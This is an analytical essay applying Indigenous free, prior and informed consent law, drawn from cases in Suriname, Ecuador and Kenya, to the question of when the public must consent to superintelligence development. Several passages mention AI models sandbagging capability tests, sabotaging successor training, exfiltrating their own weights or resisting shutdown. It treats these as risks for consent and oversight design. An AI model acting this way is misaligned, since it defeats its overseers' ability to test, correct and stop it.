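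The survival limit is also difficult to apply to humanity. If survival included everyone's traditional way of life, as it does for the Saramaka, the limit might have ruled out the steam engine. A narrower limit, covering only extinction and the permanent loss of self-government, seems more workable, but it is closer to the reading that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected when Suriname asked about the Saramaka. The court had good reason to protect a small people's culture from a state that might destroy it, but it's less obvious that humanity needs protection from changes most people would choose.

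### How the rating changes with estimates of the risk

The sliding scale depends on a project's likely effects, and experts disagree about what those would be for superintelligence. In *Saramaka*, the effects were also disputed. Suriname argued that the concessions had not affected the Saramaka's traditional interests, but the court rejected this based on evidence from maps, witnesses and experts who had visited the damaged forest. The court could consider actual damage because the logging had already happened, which judges can't do for a system that nobody has built.

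Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and are arguing for a halt, so they have a reason to emphasise high estimates. But they also cite a 2023 survey in which most AI researchers gave less than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task, while 38 per cent gave a chance of 10 per cent or more.

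Some forecasters think the risk is much smaller. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts who took part gave about 3 per cent. These forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

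The rating depends on how an assessor treats a small chance of a disaster as well as on the estimate:

| Way of treating the risk | If the chance of extinction is 0.38 per cent | If it is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Count only effects that are more likely than not | Extinction does not count | Extinction does not count |
| Multiply the number of deaths by their probability | About 30 million expected deaths, which calls for consent | About 800 million expected deaths, which calls for consent |
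| Apply the survival limit to any serious danger | Debatable | The limit probably applies |

The Expert Mechanism's use of "likely" favours the first approach, which would leave extinction out of the rating even on Bengio's estimate. Superintelligence would probably still need consent, because it would be likely to transform work, government and war. A sceptic who wanted to rate it like the small road would have to show that its effects would be modest, not just that extinction is unlikely.

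Whether the survival limit applies depends more on the estimates. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights refers in one sentence to a restriction that "endangers the very survival of the group", and in the next to one that denies its survival. A 10 per cent chance of extinction clearly endangers a group, but it doesn't necessarily deny its survival. Scher and colleagues argue that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10 per cent. By that standard, even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would be too high.

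Anaya's presumption is useful while the experts disagree, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer would have to show that its system's effects were small enough to need only consultation, and a lack of proof that they were large wouldn't be enough. But opponents could use the same presumption to block a harmless system by describing remote disasters, so assessors would need to ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen before applying it.

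### Benefits that a refusal would give up

A prohibition could also do harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, refusing it might lead to a very large number of deaths, just as refusing a gene drive that worked could lead to more deaths from malaria. The sliding scale leaves this out because it rates only the effects of carrying out a project.

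Large benefits aren't a strong reason to avoid asking for consent. They make people more likely to agree, but they don't give anyone else the right to agree for them. A mine that would make the Saramaka rich would still need their consent if it transformed their territory, and they could weigh the money against the damage themselves.

An absolute survival limit would prevent some people from making a choice that might be reasonable for them. Someone with a fatal illness, for example, might accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure. A healthy 20-year-old might prefer to wait for safer technology, and the person who gained the most might be an investor with little interest in either the cure or the added safety. The second *Saramaka* safeguard, benefit-sharing, is relevant to this last problem because the public would have much less reason to accept the risk without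 a share of the benefits.

### The difficulty of asking everyone

The case for consent may be stronger when a project affects more people, but asking them is also harder. The Saramaka people of Suriname number between 25,000 and 34,000, spread over 63 communities and some displaced ones. Even with a group that small, the state asked whether it had to consult the clan captains, the paramount chief or every individual. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights told it to let the Saramaka choose their own representatives, but the world's eight billion people have no shared custom for choosing theirs.

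Anaya's 2009 report for the United Nations suggests that most voters in a democracy may not need a special process for consenting to superintelligence. Governments owe Indigenous peoples separate consultation partly because ordinary democratic procedures usually fail to address their particular concerns. Other voters can usually rely on those procedures, but people outside the country building superintelligence can't.

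For measures that affect every Indigenous people in a country, such as a new constitution, Anaya recommends representative arrangements open to all of them. A worldwide version would be slow and expensive, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not accept difficulty as an excuse when Suriname said Indigenous and tribal land rights were too complex to put into law.

The sliding scale would also keep the number of worldwide decisions small. Most AI systems have limited effects, closer to those of the road than the dam, so existing laws and some consultation would be enough. A developer would need to seek everyone's consent only for a system that could plausibly affect everyone permanently.

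## Deciding when consent must be obtained

A developer that accepted the need for everyone's consent would still have to decide when to ask for it. It could say little about the system before training it, but if it waited until afterward, the system would already exist and people could only stop the developer from selling it. Mining companies face a similar choice, and FPIC's requirement that consent be "prior" is supposed to determine when they ask.

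### What "prior" requires

Talks have to begin at the design stage, before any decision that lets the project proceed. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples adds that talks should continue through planning, the work and the follow-up.

James Anaya set a more exact deadline in a 2013 report on extractive industries to the UN Human Rights Council. He wrote that a people should agree before the state authorises any activity related to the project, and before the company undertakes it or "commits to undertake" it. A company can commit long before it digs, for example by ordering machinery or promising ore to a buyer. Yet Anaya found that some governments grant exploration licences, sometimes by competitive bidding, before they consult anyone.

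"Prior" also means leaving people enough time to decide. Anaya thought that states should not impose deadlines, but some do. In the Philippines, 2012 rules from the NCIP, the government's commission on Indigenous peoples, give a community up to about two months to deliberate after the second of two assemblies, and bar the company from taking part. In Australia's Northern Territory, a mining company has 22 months to negotiate with the Land Council that represents the traditional Aboriginal owners, according to the Environmental Defenders Office, a legal charity. If the council makes no decision in that time, the company loses its permission to negotiate. But if the company only wants a preliminary look at the land, the law treats an owner who has not replied within two months as having agreed.

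The two systems also differ on whether people can refuse more than once. The Philippine rules call for separate consent to each major phase, such as exploration and operation, unless the agreement says otherwise. Owners in the Northern Territory can refuse only exploration. If they allow it, they have no legal right to refuse the mine that may follow, so they make their only binding decision when they know least about the mine.

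There is a commercial argument for asking only once. A company may not want to spend years looking for ore if the owners can reject the mine after it finds some. But the rule moves that risk to the owners, and a cautious owner may refuse exploration that would have been acceptable on its own.

### What remains reversible at a mine

Suppose a company wants to mine copper in a forest where an Indigenous people lives. The table shows how the choice changes as the project advances.

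| Stage | What people know about the mine | What a refusal could still prevent | What is already hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | That there may be copper | All work on the land | Little on the ground, though the company may claim compensation |
| Exploration | Roughly where the copper is and how much there is | The mine | Tracks and clearings, which let in hunters and loggers |
| Construction | The design, the cost and the expected pollution | The start of digging | Roads, dams and the removal of any homes |
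| Extraction | Many of the actual effects | Further digging | The pit, and perhaps the pollution of the river |

Anaya would add closure as a further stage, because the people have to live with whatever the company leaves behind.

Anaya considered it incompatible with FPIC to claim, as companies and governments often do, that exploration is too minor to need consent. He warned that exploring without consent creates distrust that makes a later agreement harder to reach. Exploration can also do lasting damage. Salcito describes how oil companies survey the rock by cutting a grid of trails, often 60 to 150 metres apart, across about 130 square kilometres. A forest may take decades to recover. After one survey in Ecuador, crews left unexploded charges on Indigenous land.

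Exploration may also commit a people to extraction. Some countries require a company to convert its exploration licence into a production licence within a set period and to exploit whatever it has found. There, a people that wanted to refuse an oilfield would have to refuse exploration.

### Too early, then too late

NomoGaia's audit of the IFC shows how a right to prior consent can be lost between two stages of a project. Salcito found a full negotiation in only four projects. Of 14 projects that would relocate Indigenous people, six bypassed FPIC because the company had not yet fixed the project's boundaries or mapped who lived there. The IFC also judged three oil and gas exploration projects too early for consent, although PS7 applies FPIC to project design.

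In other projects, the IFC became involved too late. Malaysia's government had already given Indigenous land to the paper company Bilt before the IFC financed it. For a highway in India, the IFC promised to apply PS7 "going forward", but the evictions had already happened and nobody knew where the displaced people had gone.

The Indian company JK Paper expanded onto tribal land with IFC funding in 2006, without asking the people there whether they wanted to supply its mill. When the IFC invested again in 2017, it wrote in its documents that village decisions about selling bamboo should follow "FPIC principles". A village could still give real consent to its next sale of bamboo, but it was too late for prior consent to the expansion.

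As a partial answer, Anaya's report recommends that companies inheriting a project avoid buying "tainted assets", such as permits that an earlier owner obtained in violation of Indigenous rights. If lenders applied the same rule, a company would have less to gain from clearing the land first and seeking finance afterwards.

An AI developer could give both excuses. Before training, it could say that it didn't yet know what the system would do, so there was nothing to ask about. Afterwards, it could say that the system already existed and the only question left was how to use it. A consent rule would have to specify a point between these two stages where the developer must stop and obtain consent.

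### The stages of AI development

Developers first train a large model on huge amounts of data in the main training run. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason or work as an agent. They use the model inside the company and may eventually release it. These stages overlap, since a company may be building one data centre while it trains a model in another. The table applies the questions from the mine case to a developer that intends to build superintelligence.

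| Stage | What is known | What the developer has committed | What the public could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research aim | The goal, but not the method or the result | Salaries, and its reputation | The whole project |
| Financing and data centres | The cost, the site and the planned computing power | Investors' money, land and power contracts | Any use of the computers for superintelligence |
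| Main training run | The size of the run, and a forecast of average performance | Months of expensive computing | Starting the run, or finishing it |
| Later training | How the model performs on tests | A model that someone could copy or steal | Training in specific skills, such as doing AI research alone |
| Use inside the company | More about its behaviour, though mostly to the company | Research and software that depend on the model | Access to sensitive systems, and work on the next model |
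| Public release | What staff and outside testers have found | Probably the training of a successor | Sales, and publication of the model's weights |

If Anaya's deadline applied here, the developer would need consent before it raised money to build superintelligence, because that is when it commits itself. The case is less clear for a data centre that could also run ordinary models. A mining company has little use for a mine it isn't allowed to dig, but a developer refused permission to train a superintelligence could still rent out its computers. Seeking consent after building the data centre but before the training run would therefore be late by the standard for mines, but the developer would lose less if the public refused.

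### Why asking at release is too late

For most products, release is a sensible time to ask for consent, because the public is first exposed to the risk then. A sceptic who thinks AI will do harm mainly through widespread use could reasonably prefer that timing for AI too. But campaigners for a ban on superintelligence fear a system that escapes its developer's control, which could happen before any customer had used it.

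Companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) explains that an internal model may be able to reach the company's training systems, security controls and the weights of other models. It could sabotage the training of its successor or copy its own weights to somewhere the company doesn't control. An employee could also misuse or steal it. If the public refused to allow the release of such a model, the company could still use it internally, and all of these risks would remain.

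A company might also decide never to release its best model. A model that speeds up AI research could be worth more kept secret than sold, since selling it would also help competitors. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant thought that companies would keep the original and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. If consent were required only at release, the public would then be asked about the imitations but not the original.

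Companies already use their most advanced models before the public can. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally by 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A model of the same class became generally available in June. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, although the gap has since shortened for some models.

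Some of this internal use is research on AI itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Amodei has also described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Writing code is only part of research, and these are executives' descriptions of their own companies. Outsiders have little other evidence, because internal use involves no customers or independent testers who could report on it.

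The law has started to deal with internal use, but mainly through reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report every three months by default. Developers must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforceable only once a company released a system externally. The EU's AI Act probably covers some internal use but exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper observe that such laws carry over the assumption that a product becomes risky when it reaches the market.

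Other industries face checks much earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies submit their trial plans to US regulators before testing begins, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Regulators make these decisions, not the public, but the examples show that a government can supervise a dangerous technology before anyone sells it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If the public were instead asked at the very beginning, when a refusal would be least disruptive, the developer could not yet describe the finished system, its abilities or its likely effects. Supporters could promise a cure for cancer and opponents could warn of extinction, but voters would have no test results to help them judge either claim.

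David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, society can control a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". By then, companies have invested in the technology, customers rely on it, and both will resist a change.

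The mine has the same problem in a milder form. Its owners can learn from thousands of earlier mines, but nobody has experience of a superintelligence. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Governments have usually done better with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a new kind of factory that emits known pollutants. They have found it harder to manage broad, poorly defined capabilities and risks that depend on how society responds, and superintelligence involves both. But the article finds that governments have managed risks from research itself comparatively well, which is mildly encouraging if the main danger arises in the laboratory.

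The article adds that regulators often catch up with a technology after it has spread, as they did with polluting cars. This delay is workable only if the damage builds slowly enough for regulators to correct it. If a system could permanently take control from people, regulators might have no later chance to act.

Collingridge thought society could avoid having to choose between ignorance and helplessness. According to Genus and Stirling, the remedies he proposed included keeping several technical options open and choosing systems whose faults people could correct. For example, a country that relied on many small power plants could change course more easily than one that depended on a few very large ones.

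Phased consent follows similar reasoning. People can agree to a first step without knowing where the project will end, if the step is reversible and they can refuse the next one. They learn from each stage, as the owners of a forest learn from exploration how large a mine would be. As with gene drives, this works only until the first irreversible step.

### Possible trigger points

A phased process needs triggers, events that oblige the developer to stop and ask for consent. The easiest trigger to measure is the amount of computing used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A developer plans this amount in advance, so a threshold can apply before training begins.

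Some laws already use such thresholds to trigger duties such as reporting and risk assessment, though not consent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later training as well as the main run, so a developer can't stay under it by moving work out of the main run.

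The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Some existing models exceed the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times that much computing, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about five times. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model.

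Computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. A computing threshold that was cautious in 2026 could be too loose a few years later unless someone kept lowering it. It could also apply to a large but harmless model, such as one that forecasts the weather.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. A developer could be required to seek consent once tests showed that a model could carry out a major cyberattack or run a research project unaided. But the developer has to train the model before testing it, and a model may deliberately do badly on the tests to hide its abilities. Tests would be more useful for deciding whether the next training run needs consent. If one model came close to a dangerous ability, the developer would need consent to train anything more powerful, just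 as exploration results inform a decision about a mine.

Tests could also start the public discussion in good time. *Artificial Canaries* proposes looking for early warning signs in AI progress, partly to give people time to debate what they want from the technology. These signs need not prove that a model is dangerous, so they could appear well before the formal request for consent.

A third possible trigger is when AI systems begin to do most AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before this point because they fear such systems could produce a vastly superhuman successor within months or a few years. The public would then have very little time to consider the next request. Scher and colleagues cite some independent experts who forecast that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033.

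This trigger is the closest to what campaigners fear but the hardest to observe. Automation is likely to be gradual. AI may first write the code, then run the experiments, then choose which experiments to run. Kwon and Casper note that companies can modify internal systems continuously, without the separate versions that a public product has. Developers who judged for themselves whether the trigger had been met would have the same conflict of interest as companies that apply PS7's triggers to their own projects. An outside body would therefore need regular figures on how much of the work AI was doing and the power to verify them.

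The triggers could be used together. A company would need consent before starting a training run above a high computing threshold, which could be lowered if tests showed warning signs. It would need separate consent before using a model to automate most of its research, even if training that model had not reached the threshold. It would need consent again before releasing a model, because release brings its own risks.

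Developers could not ask the whole world about every new model. The Philippine rules suggest a way to make fewer requests, because one agreement may cover several phases if its terms include them. The public could consent to a programme with stated limits on computing, capabilities and internal use. An independent body could check that the developer stayed within those limits, and the developer would need fresh consent to exceed any of them. The limits would have to be specific, since a general statement of support does not count as consent under FPIC.

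### Whether the "prior" moment has passed

It may already be too late for prior consent. Several companies have announced that they want to build superintelligence, raised money, built data centres and trained increasingly capable models, all without first obtaining anything like public consent. By the standard Anaya applied to mines, they committed themselves long ago.

A company could conclude from this that there is no longer any point in asking for consent, but that would reward it for starting without permission. A critic could conclude that any agreement reached now would be invalid, but that would leave the public with no way to approve a project it might come to want.

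The public can still consent to what has not yet happened. Nobody has built superintelligence, and each larger training run or wider internal use requires a new decision. Under FPIC, a people keeps its right to refuse a mine even if nobody consulted it about exploration. Its later consent would not excuse the earlier breach. JK Paper's case shows why a process that starts late should not claim to cover what was done before it began.

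Seeking consent late does make refusal harder, because by then jobs, pensions and other companies' software might depend on the developer going ahead. Physical projects create the same pressure, as when the owners of Norway's Fosen wind farms built turbines while a court case was pending. A government could reduce this pressure by announcing now that it will not compensate developers for money spent on superintelligence if the public refuses. It would be less able to protect everyone else who had come to rely on the project.

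Competition also limits how long a country can deliberate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A process as long as the Northern Territory's 22 months would take more than three times that. If only American developers had to wait, the public might refuse a system at home and get a foreign one instead. The public will therefore probably have enough time for a real decision only if the leading countries agree to wait.

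Discussing AI governance in general, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". Under phased consent, a decision can be deferred only while people can still stop the project. If a system might be able to resist shutdown once it was running, the developer would need consent before training it, even if no one could yet say much about what it would do.

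## Giving full information and keeping the choice free

A developer that asks for consent before training a system is asking people to decide about something that doesn't exist yet. Under FPIC, the developer must still inform them and must not pressure them. Few companies would dispute either duty in principle, so it helps to turn "informed" and "free" into questions whose answers an outsider could check.

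### The disclosure check

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples lists what a people should know about a project before deciding on it. The last column of this table applies the list to superintelligence.

| What to disclose | For a mine | For superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and size | The type of mine and the land it needs | The type of system and the computing power it needs |
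| Pace | When digging starts and how fast it expands | When training starts and how soon a successor could follow |
| Reversibility | Whether the forest and river would recover | Whether people could shut the system down and delete every copy |
| Scope | Which villages and hunting grounds it affects | Which work, government and military decisions it could take over |
| Reasons | Why the company wants this ore from this place | Why narrower AI systems would not do |
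| Impact studies | Effects on water, health and sacred sites | Effects on safety, jobs and self-government |
| Benefits | Jobs, compensation and a share of the revenue | Who would own the profits and what everyone else would get |
| Possible harms | Pollution, accidents, an influx of outsiders | Misuse, loss of control, extinction |

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has quoted a similar list from the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues. The list also includes how long the project will last and who will carry it out.

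The information also has to be in a form people can understand. A 200-page technical report would be useless to most voters, even if every sentence in it was true. Explaining a new technology is hard. Target Malaria used pictures and a play to explain its mosquito release in Bana, and almost half of the residents asked still couldn't fully describe the release.

The Expert Mechanism wants a people's institutions to have enough money to handle technical questions without losing their independence. A village can rarely afford its own hydrologist, but it has good reason to doubt one the mining company picked. The company could pay into a fund and let the villagers, or a body they trust, choose the advisers. An AI developer could pay for advice to the public in the same way.

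### The freedom check

The Expert Mechanism's account of "free" covers the relationship between the two sides as well as the moment of decision. It suggests five questions:

- *Threats.* Has anyone harassed, prosecuted or attacked opponents, or sent soldiers?
- *Manipulation.* Has anyone misled people about the project or about what a refusal would do?
- *Division.* Has the developer gone around the people's own leaders, or set up rival ones?
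- *Conditional services.* Would people lose a service or a right by saying no?
- *Control of the process.* Did the people help to decide how, when and where the talks would happen, and could they walk away?

An oil company in Ecuador managed to fail nearly all of them.

### The Sarayaku and the oil company

The Sarayaku are a Kichwa people of about 1,200 in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1996 Ecuador's state oil company signed a contract covering 200,000 hectares of forest with a consortium that included the oil company CGC. About 65 per cent of the area was Sarayaku land, but the state never consulted them. In *Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described how CGC tried to get their agreement.

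CGC offered to send a medical team to several Sarayaku communities. To get treatment, patients had to sign a list, which would serve as a letter asking for the company's work to continue. CGC also paid individuals to recruit others and offered personal gifts. In May 2000 it offered $60,000 for development projects and 500 jobs for the men. The Sarayaku's general assembly rejected the offer the next month, partly because it expected the money to cause conflict between communities. Four neighbouring communities signed agreements with the company.

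In 2001 CGC hired a team of sociologists and anthropologists to manage community relations. Members of the Sarayaku said the team's strategy was to divide communities, manipulate leaders and discredit those who objected. Their lawyers said the company created a "Community of Independents of Sarayaku" that it could reach an agreement with.

Exploration went ahead without the Sarayaku's agreement. Between October 2002 and February 2003, CGC loaded 467 holes with about 1,433 kilograms of explosives to survey the rock. The armed forces provided security at times. Almost all the explosives were still there when the court ruled in June 2012.

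Ecuador had argued that CGC sought an "understanding" with the communities. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights replied that a state can't delegate its duty to consult to a private company, least of all to the one that wants to extract the oil. The state, not the communities, also has to prove that the consultation was adequate. Good faith rules out bribing leaders, setting up parallel leaders or negotiating with individual members.

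The information was also inadequate. A firm working for CGC had written the environmental study without the Sarayaku's participation, and the study left out the social, spiritual and cultural effects. The court found no evidence that CGC had presented the study's contents to the Sarayaku.

The court accepted much of the account of CGC's tactics because Ecuador did not dispute it. CGC was not a party to the case, so these findings are weaker than ones the company could have contested. But Ecuador had little reason to let false claims stand, and it admitted responsibility when the judges visited Sarayaku territory in April 2012.

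### Two copies of an agreement in Turkana

People can also lack information when a company makes a real effort to inform them. Tullow Oil was exploring in Turkana, a poor, dry county in northern Kenya where 82 per cent of residents have no formal education. The IFC's $50 million investment in Tullow's partner, Africa Oil, in 2015 brought the project under PS7. In 2016 Tullow asked two communities for two four-hectare plots, where it would drill wells to measure the Ngamia and Amosing oilfields.

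Oxfam's *Testing Community Consent* (2017) drew on interviews with nearly 200 people, including residents, officials and Tullow's staff. All but one thought that the company's dealings with communities had improved since 2015. But only two people in the communities apparently had copies of the final agreements. The area chief couldn't find his, and the other holder was away. Tullow said it had extensive records on paper and video but did not let the researchers see them.

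Without the documents, people disagreed about what had happened. Their estimates of the number of meetings ranged from two to 15. Tullow had agreed to provide short-term jobs and pay about $70,000 for each plot, but many residents spoke of classrooms and school desks, which the company had promised in 2014 and delivered late. Nobody knew how long Tullow planned to use the land. A local official learned during the research that a document named him head of the committee that would manage the money.

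The meetings also left people out. Tullow held them during the day, when women from the herding villages were out with their animals, and some families spent months away on migration routes. "Tullow is like our father," one elder said, and residents said the company was their only source of information because the county government had stayed away. Tullow's staff said they had invited county officials.

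Oxfam did not use a representative sample or count the answers to each question, so its findings can't show exactly how many people misunderstood the deal. The missing documents are firmer evidence. A settlement about 40 kilometres away had kept copies of its own agreement, so the problem was avoidable. In its reply, Tullow Oil welcomed the recommendations and promised to work with the IFC on access to documents and women's participation.

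The most serious gap was that the talks covered two test wells but, as far as Oxfam could find, not what would follow if the tests went well, such as a pipeline across herding routes and decades of production. Gulf Energy, a different company, began drilling at Amosing in November 2026, and the first phase of production also includes Ngamia, according to allAfrica (2026). The contract runs for 25 years. Ang’ela reported in *Turkana residents renew calls for greater share and transparency* that residents wanted rules on revenue and accountability before production began. By 2 December, Kenya's president had launched the first consignment of oil, according to allAfrica. Someone may have explained production to the communities after 2017, but they gave up land for the test wells in 2016, apparently without hearing what could follow.

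### When the state runs the process

The *Sarayaku* ruling makes the state responsible for consultation, which works only if the state is willing to hear a refusal. *Environmental Violence Engaged* examines three conflicts over mining, oil and gas in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. State agencies there disregarded projects' effects and Indigenous land rights, which let them deny that the projects overlapped with Indigenous territory and so withhold consultation. The study attributes this to national governments that favoured extraction. Three conflicts can't show how common this is, but they show that consultation can fail before it begins.

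The legal right may also be narrow. Torres Wong (2019), in *El peligroso nexo entre la industria extractiva*, notes that several Latin American countries have recognised prior consultation without adding specific environmental guarantees for Indigenous territories. A community could therefore be properly consulted and still lose its river to environmental damage.

Wilson (2020), in *Voluntary standards and FPIC*, reviewed 84 research papers on how voluntary certification schemes and similar initiatives apply consent in industries such as mining, forestry and palm oil. Companies now accept FPIC as a norm, but Wilson found much less evidence that they apply it successfully. Some auditors had conflicts of interest, and others lacked time, funding or knowledge of Indigenous rights. Documented successes are scarce partly because many projects are in remote places and have been little studied.

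For AI, this is a reason not to let either developers or an enthusiastic government run the process alone. A government that sees superintelligence as a source of military power has much the same conflict of interest as one that wants oil revenue. An independent commission would be better, especially if opponents of the project helped choose its members and write its questions. A developer might prefer to ask how it should govern superintelligence, while the commission could first ask whether people want anyone to build it.

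### What AI developers disclose

When leading developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, the dangers testers looked for and the safeguards. California's SB 53 makes part of this compulsory. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They may remove trade secrets and details whose disclosure would harm security.

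These documents cover some of the disclosure list, mainly the system's nature and possible harms, but coverage of the rest is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic study, scored major developers on how much they revealed about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and the computing power they used.

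The public learns much less about unreleased models, although a consent process would most need to cover these. SB 53 requires reports on internal use, but they go to a state emergency agency, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Outsiders usually can't see a developer's timetable for the next model, its unpublished test results or its plans for handing research over to AI.

Some of this secrecy protects the public. A test report that explained how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and publishing a model's weights would let anyone copy it. Independent assessors could examine such material in confidence and publish their conclusions. Developers seem to have much less justification for hiding their aims, their timetables or the fact that a model failed a safety test.

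A developer could also repeat the Turkana mistake while disclosing a lot. It might publish everything about its next training run but not mention that it plans to use the resulting model to design a much more powerful one. That would be like describing a test well in full without mentioning the oilfield it was meant to lead to.

### Yampolskiy's argument that consent is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no amount of disclosure would be enough for consent. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described developing superintelligence as an experiment on human subjects, which is ethical only if they consent. He argued that people can consent only to something they understand, and since nobody can explain or predict a superintelligence, no developer can get the consent needed to run the experiment ethically.

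The claim about prediction comes from his earlier work. A person who could foresee every decision of a more intelligent system would be at least as intelligent as that system. By definition, people could not do this with a superintelligence.

A chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Similarly, engineers might be able to show that a system would stay within certain limits without knowing what it would do inside them. Nobody has shown this for superintelligence, but the argument about intelligence doesn't prove it impossible.

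Patients also consent to drugs whose effects nobody fully knows, and doctors tell them about the uncertainty as part of informing them. But a drug trial has limits. The patient knows the dose, can usually leave, and mostly risks only their own health. Yampolskiy's argument is strong here, because a developer that could not say whether its system might escape control, or how likely that was, would be asking people to accept a risk with no known limit.

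The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that public buy-in could help to end. If buy-in requires informed consent, and informed consent is impossible, the prohibition can never end. Some campaigners might welcome a permanent prohibition, but the Statement doesn't ask for one.

Under FPIC, a lack of information invalidates a people's agreement but not its refusal, because a people may withhold consent on the grounds that the process was deficient and can change its mind when it learns more. This asymmetry favours waiting until developers can describe the limits of what they want to build.

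### Van de Poel's social experiments

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, starts from a similar problem but reaches a less absolute conclusion. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that people can't learn all the effects of a new technology before society starts using it. He therefore treats its introduction as a kind of social experiment and asks when such an experiment is acceptable. He considers individual informed consent a poor test, because the experimenters don't know all the hazards and may not be able to identify everyone affected.

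Van de Poel instead proposes 16 conditions based on the principles of medical ethics. Several limit the harm an experiment can do. Experimenters should go ahead only if they have no other reasonable way to learn what they need to know. They should contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid making society dependent on the technology, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

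Other conditions protect people's right to decide. The experimenters should inform the people affected, who should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. These conditions come close to FPIC, but they require continuing control instead of complete knowledge.

The framework suits many AI systems. A hospital could try a diagnostic model on one ward, compare its performance with that of the hospital's doctors and switch it off if patients did worse. For a more powerful system, an independent inspector could enforce stopping rules the developer had accepted beforehand. The rules might require a halt if the system tried to copy itself, hid an ability during a test or did something its monitors could not explain.

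Several of the conditions would be hard to meet for superintelligence. Nobody could withdraw from a world that contained it or compensate the victims of extinction. A stopping rule is also useless if the system can prevent people from applying it. Van de Poel's framework could therefore justify carefully limited steps towards superintelligence, but not the final step unless the earlier ones had shown that people could contain the result. In practice this is fairly close to Yampolskiy's position, although it leaves open that better evidence could change the answer.

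### "A rival will build it anyway"

Suppose an American developer tells voters that a Chinese company will build superintelligence within a year, whatever the voters decide. If this is true, voters need to know it, because it affects what a refusal would achieve. But the claim also puts heavy pressure on them to agree.

Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone who makes a threat will bring about the bad outcome if the other person refuses, while someone who gives a warning reports an outcome they don't control. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, Ecuador's energy minister declared in October 2003 that oil exploration would go ahead with or without the Sarayaku's consent. He may have been truthful, but this was still a threat, because his government controlled whether the exploration happened.

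A developer's statement about a rival is usually closer to a warning, but it becomes more coercive the more the developer could do to stop the race. Two companies might each tell the public that the other will go ahead. Both may be right, but only because neither will stop first. If one of them rejects a workable agreement to stop together, it helps create the danger it cites as a reason for the public to consent. Similarly, CGC could have truthfully told the Sarayaku that four of their neighbours had signed, but CGC had itself sought those signatures.

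A true statement can also manipulate people by leaving something out. A developer that cites a rival as a reason to build superintelligence should disclose how far behind the rival is, how it knows, and whether the two governments have discussed a joint halt. It should also say whether it supports such a halt. Voters who hear only that one side or the other will build superintelligence may not realise that they could ask for neither to build it.

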